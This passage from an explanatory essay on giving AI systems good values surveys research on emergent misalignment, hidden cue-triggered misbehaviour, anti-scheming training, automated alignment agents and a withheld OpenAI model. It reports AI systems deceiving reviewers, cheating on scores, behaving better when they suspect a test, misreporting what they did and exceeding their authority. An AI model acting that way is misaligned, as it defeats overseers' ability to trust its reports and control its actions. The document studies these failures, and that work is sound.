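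Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad code strengthens the villains, because a villain would be likely to write such code, and the model then shows the villain's other behaviour too. Some of the reasoning models wrote about having a "bad boy persona" while working out their answers.

Studies in 2026 have mostly supported this account and added detail. Nadaf studied only one model, which has 14 billion parameters. Looking for the persona before giving the model any bad training, Nadaf found a pattern of activity common to four unrelated subjects. Blocking the pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while adding it to the untouched model raised them to 45.4%. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, and editing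 the model after fine-tuning didn't remove the misalignment.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) traced persona features to a million web documents of the kind used in pretraining, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on invented questions and answers with the same content did. Apparently the model learns the character from the stories, and the question-and-answer format teaches the assistant to play it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful training may also weaken the model's ability to keep its characters distinct.

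This counts against Musk's hope that accurate training data will produce a good AI, because an accurate history of the twentieth century includes many villains. LeCun could reply that his world models would learn mainly from video and might have no such characters to draw on. That seems plausible, but it wouldn't help a guardrail for honest or kind conversation, which would have to learn from human language.

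### Remedies that leave something behind

The damage is easy to reverse, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues retrained their misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of malicious answers fell to 0.1%. Retraining on correct health advice worked almost as well. They cautioned that so little retraining might not fix other kinds of misalignment.

Another remedy acts during the bad training itself. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every harmful training example and removed it after training. Because the instruction accounts for the bad behaviour, training changes the model's character less. The method substantially reduced misalignment in three settings. Anthropic now uses a version of it to train Claude, after finding that it prevented 75% to 90% of the misalignment that came from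 learning to cheat.

Dubiński and colleagues then checked whether such remedies remove the problem or hide it. They asked the treated models the usual questions with and without a cue from the bad training, such as an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

| Training | Misaligned, usual questions | Misaligned, with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
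| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | near zero | 0.41% |

The last row is fairly encouraging, since a lot of good training afterwards removed nearly all of the effect, even with the cue. In the other rows, a developer who asked only the usual questions would have approved a model that still had the problem. The cues can also be hard to guess. After training on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

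The results for inoculated models bear on Musk's theory. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with the "evil assistant" instruction, the system prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" elicited misaligned answers. A prompt telling it not to worry about offending the politically correct, much like the one behind Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025, elicited even more. Neither prompt had this effect on a GPT-4.1 without that training. A developer therefore can't make a model truth-seeking just by telling it to be, because the same prompt leads to different behaviour in models with different training.

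There is also some support for Musk's "Waluigi problem", his fear that teaching an AI a value makes it easy to flip the AI to the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions as Hitler would, with an inoculating instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Some of the resulting models called themselves Hitler when the system prompt told them *never* to adopt an unexpected character, so an instruction can evoke the behavior it forbids. Truth-seeking has no special protection, though, since a truth-seeking prompt was among those that set off the misalignment in the other experiment.

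Researchers are still improving these methods. Dubiński and colleagues found that, with inoculation, including the model's reasoning in the training data reduced misaligned answers under the original instruction from 18.4% to 3.1%. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied inoculation at an earlier stage of training and reduced misalignment outside the subject of the bad training from 41% to 17%.

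### Writing the values down

Developers don't normally train models on sabotage, so the experiments above are better evidence of how values go wrong than of how often they do. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is the most public attempt to give a model good values. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have and lists several Claude models among its contributors. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document to generate training examples and to rank Claude's answers. The constitution contains a few absolute bans, such as one on helping with biological weapons, but otherwise relies on principles instead of fixed rules.

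Anthropic also uses character training, which it described in 2024. Claude writes several answers to a message and ranks them by how well they fit a chosen trait. Anthropic then trains Claude on the rankings. One of the traits was curiosity, Musk's favourite value, so a rival of his was already training for it along with other traits.

Anthropic thinks good values are more likely to take hold if it explains its reasons for them. The insecure-code experiment gives this some support, because the reason for writing the code changed what the model learned from it. The company concedes that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". Claude's good scores for honesty are consistent with the method working, but they reflect all of its training. To measure the constitution's effect, Anthropic would have to compare Claude with a copy that had received all the same training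 except the document and the training based on it.

### Training against scheming

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception, published a study of covert actions, in which a model secretly withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to recall a written set of principles against scheming and reason about them before acting. Across a range of tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

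That is roughly a thirtyfold reduction, and it held in unfamiliar situations, which is what LeCun says fine-tuning can't achieve. The caveat is that the trained models remarked more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and they behaved better when they thought so. The measured rate mixes two kinds of case:

measured rate = a × (rate when the model suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't),

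where a is the share of tests it recognises. Suppose, for illustration, that a model spots nine tests in ten and always behaves in those, but acts covertly 4% of the time otherwise. Its measured rate would be 0.1 × 4%, or 0.4%, and its rate in real use, where there is no test to spot, would be 4%. The researchers found that awareness explained part of the improvement, though not all of it. So the training probably did reduce scheming, by an amount that the headline figures overstate.

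### Letting AI do the aligning

If researchers can measure an alignment failure, AI can now do much of the work of fixing it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study largely from Anthropic, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents had up to two days to read the literature, propose training methods, try them on a small open model for about half an hour at a time, and share their results.

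The study scored each method by how much of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed:

closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before).

A model that goes from 40% to 70% on a test of honesty has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to improve the models' results on several such tests at once. The score was the geometric mean of the progress on each test, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero, however well it did on the others. The study also rejected methods that made the models noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

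The leading method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on another test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then audited the models in simulated conversations of one, three and five turns, and the treated models did better on almost every failure at each length. The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In two runs on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

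The agents also did better than people. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. The difference in cost may matter more than which did better, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers earned $150.

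The monitors caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve their plans. None of the methods that the study reported came from cheating. Still, the occasional deception is a reason for caution about using such agents to train other models to be honest.

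The study's main lesson for Musk and LeCun is that a developer who wanted to install curiosity about the universe, or empathy, would first need tests that distinguish the real trait from an imitation. The agents succeeded because each failure already had several good tests, which gave them measurable results to improve. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether their gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which companies use to make models into capable agents.

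### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests why that omission matters. The company planned to release the model in October 2026 but announced in late September that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had authority to carry out. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that in some cases the model turned to outside tools even when that could be unsafe.

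OpenAI didn't intend any of this. It had trained against covert behaviour a year earlier, although it isn't clear whether GPT-6.1 Astra received a version of that training. In a partial explanation, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the new model was better at avoiding "model laziness", the habit of giving up when a task becomes hard. She said the company had struggled to make a model that pushes through obstacles but stops at the limits of its authority. The same barrier can be an obstacle or a limit, depending on whether the agent is authorised to get past it. Training that rewards getting past barriers teaches the difference only if it also penalises doing so without authorisation.

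The episode also shows safety testing working, since OpenAI found the problem before the public did and cancelled a launch because of it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* describes a model designed to complete tasks without human help, the kind of work where such faults do the most damage. But this newer, more capable model did worse than its predecessor on values its developers were trying to instil, so good conduct in one model doesn't guarantee good conduct in the next.

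### Would a different value be easier to install?

Like Musk, Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks that the right choice of value makes the task easier. He told Patel in a November 2025 interview that it may be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life, meaning every being that can feel, than one that cares about humans alone, "because the AI itself will be sentient". He argued that people understand others with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, because that is the most efficient way to do it, and that empathy, including empathy for animals, emerges as a result.

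His value has a clear advantage over Musk's. A curious AI would protect people only while they were interesting, but an AI that cared about sentient beings would care about people for their own sake. His claim about ease is weaker, because it assumes that the AI will be sentient, which nobody knows how to test, and that modelling other minds leads to caring about them. Con artists model other minds well without caring about the people they deceive. The evidence on emergent misalignment even suggests that when a language model uses the same machinery to represent others and itself, this can do harm, because a model that represents villains well enough to imitate them can start behaving like one.

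Even in people, the empathy Sutskever describes is limited. Most people dislike seeing an animal suffer, yet most eat meat from farms where they would not want to see how the animals are treated.

Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so caring for all of them might be a poor way to keep people in control. Sutskever accepted that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion. He also said that if a sufficiently powerful system single-mindedly pursued even a sensible goal like this one, "we might not like the results", and he wanted some cap on the power of the strongest systems. He described people's ability to teach an AI human values as fragile, and said that a lot depends on making learning generalise more reliably, which he considers unsolved. Like Musk's proposal, his still needs a dependable way to give an AI the chosen value.

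A laboratory could test now whether concern for all sentient beings is easier to instill than concern for people. It could train one copy of a model on examples of concern for people and another on the same number of examples of concern for all sentient beings, then compare how well each copy's concern extended to situations missing from its training. If Sutskever is right, the second copy should do better, including in its treatment of people. The result would be useful, though it wouldn't settle whether a much more capable system would keep the value.

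### Tests of systems more capable than their testers

Testing can miss rare failures. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n, so after 3,000 clean results the rate could still be about one in a thousand. Failures triggered by hidden cues are even harder to detect. Suppose a model misbehaves a quarter of the time when a cue is present, and the cue appears in one conversation in 10,000. A tester who samples 10,000 ordinary conversations has only about a 22% chance of seeing the problem, but a service with a million conversations a day would produce about 25 cases daily.

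More testing helps with rare failures, but not with a model that can tell when it is being tested, or one whose work the testers can't judge. The insecure code in Betley's experiment is a small example of the second problem. Code with a security hole can run well, so a user who isn't a programmer would give the model good marks for it. When a model knows more than everyone who grades it, every tester is in that user's position, and training on their marks would reward work with hidden faults.

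One response is to use each generation of AI to help align a slightly stronger one. Chen and colleagues tested one such step. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its best set of about 2,400 examples brought the model to 65% on an audit of the ten failures, while the released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. That is impressive for so little data, though people designed the audit and could still check its results. The approach also needs every step to succeed. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on the intended values intact, ten generations would have about a 60% chance.

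Another response is to look inside the model, where good behaviour may be harder to fake. When Wang and colleagues mixed a little bad data into GPT-4o's training, the toxic persona feature became more active once 5% of the examples were bad, while the model's answers still looked entirely normal. This is a hopeful result for anyone who wants to check a model's values without relying on behaviour alone. But they describe their case as relatively easy, because they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for and could compare the model with a copy from before the bad training. Developers of a superhuman system might have neither advantage. If its values had been wrong from the start, there would be no good copy to compare it with.
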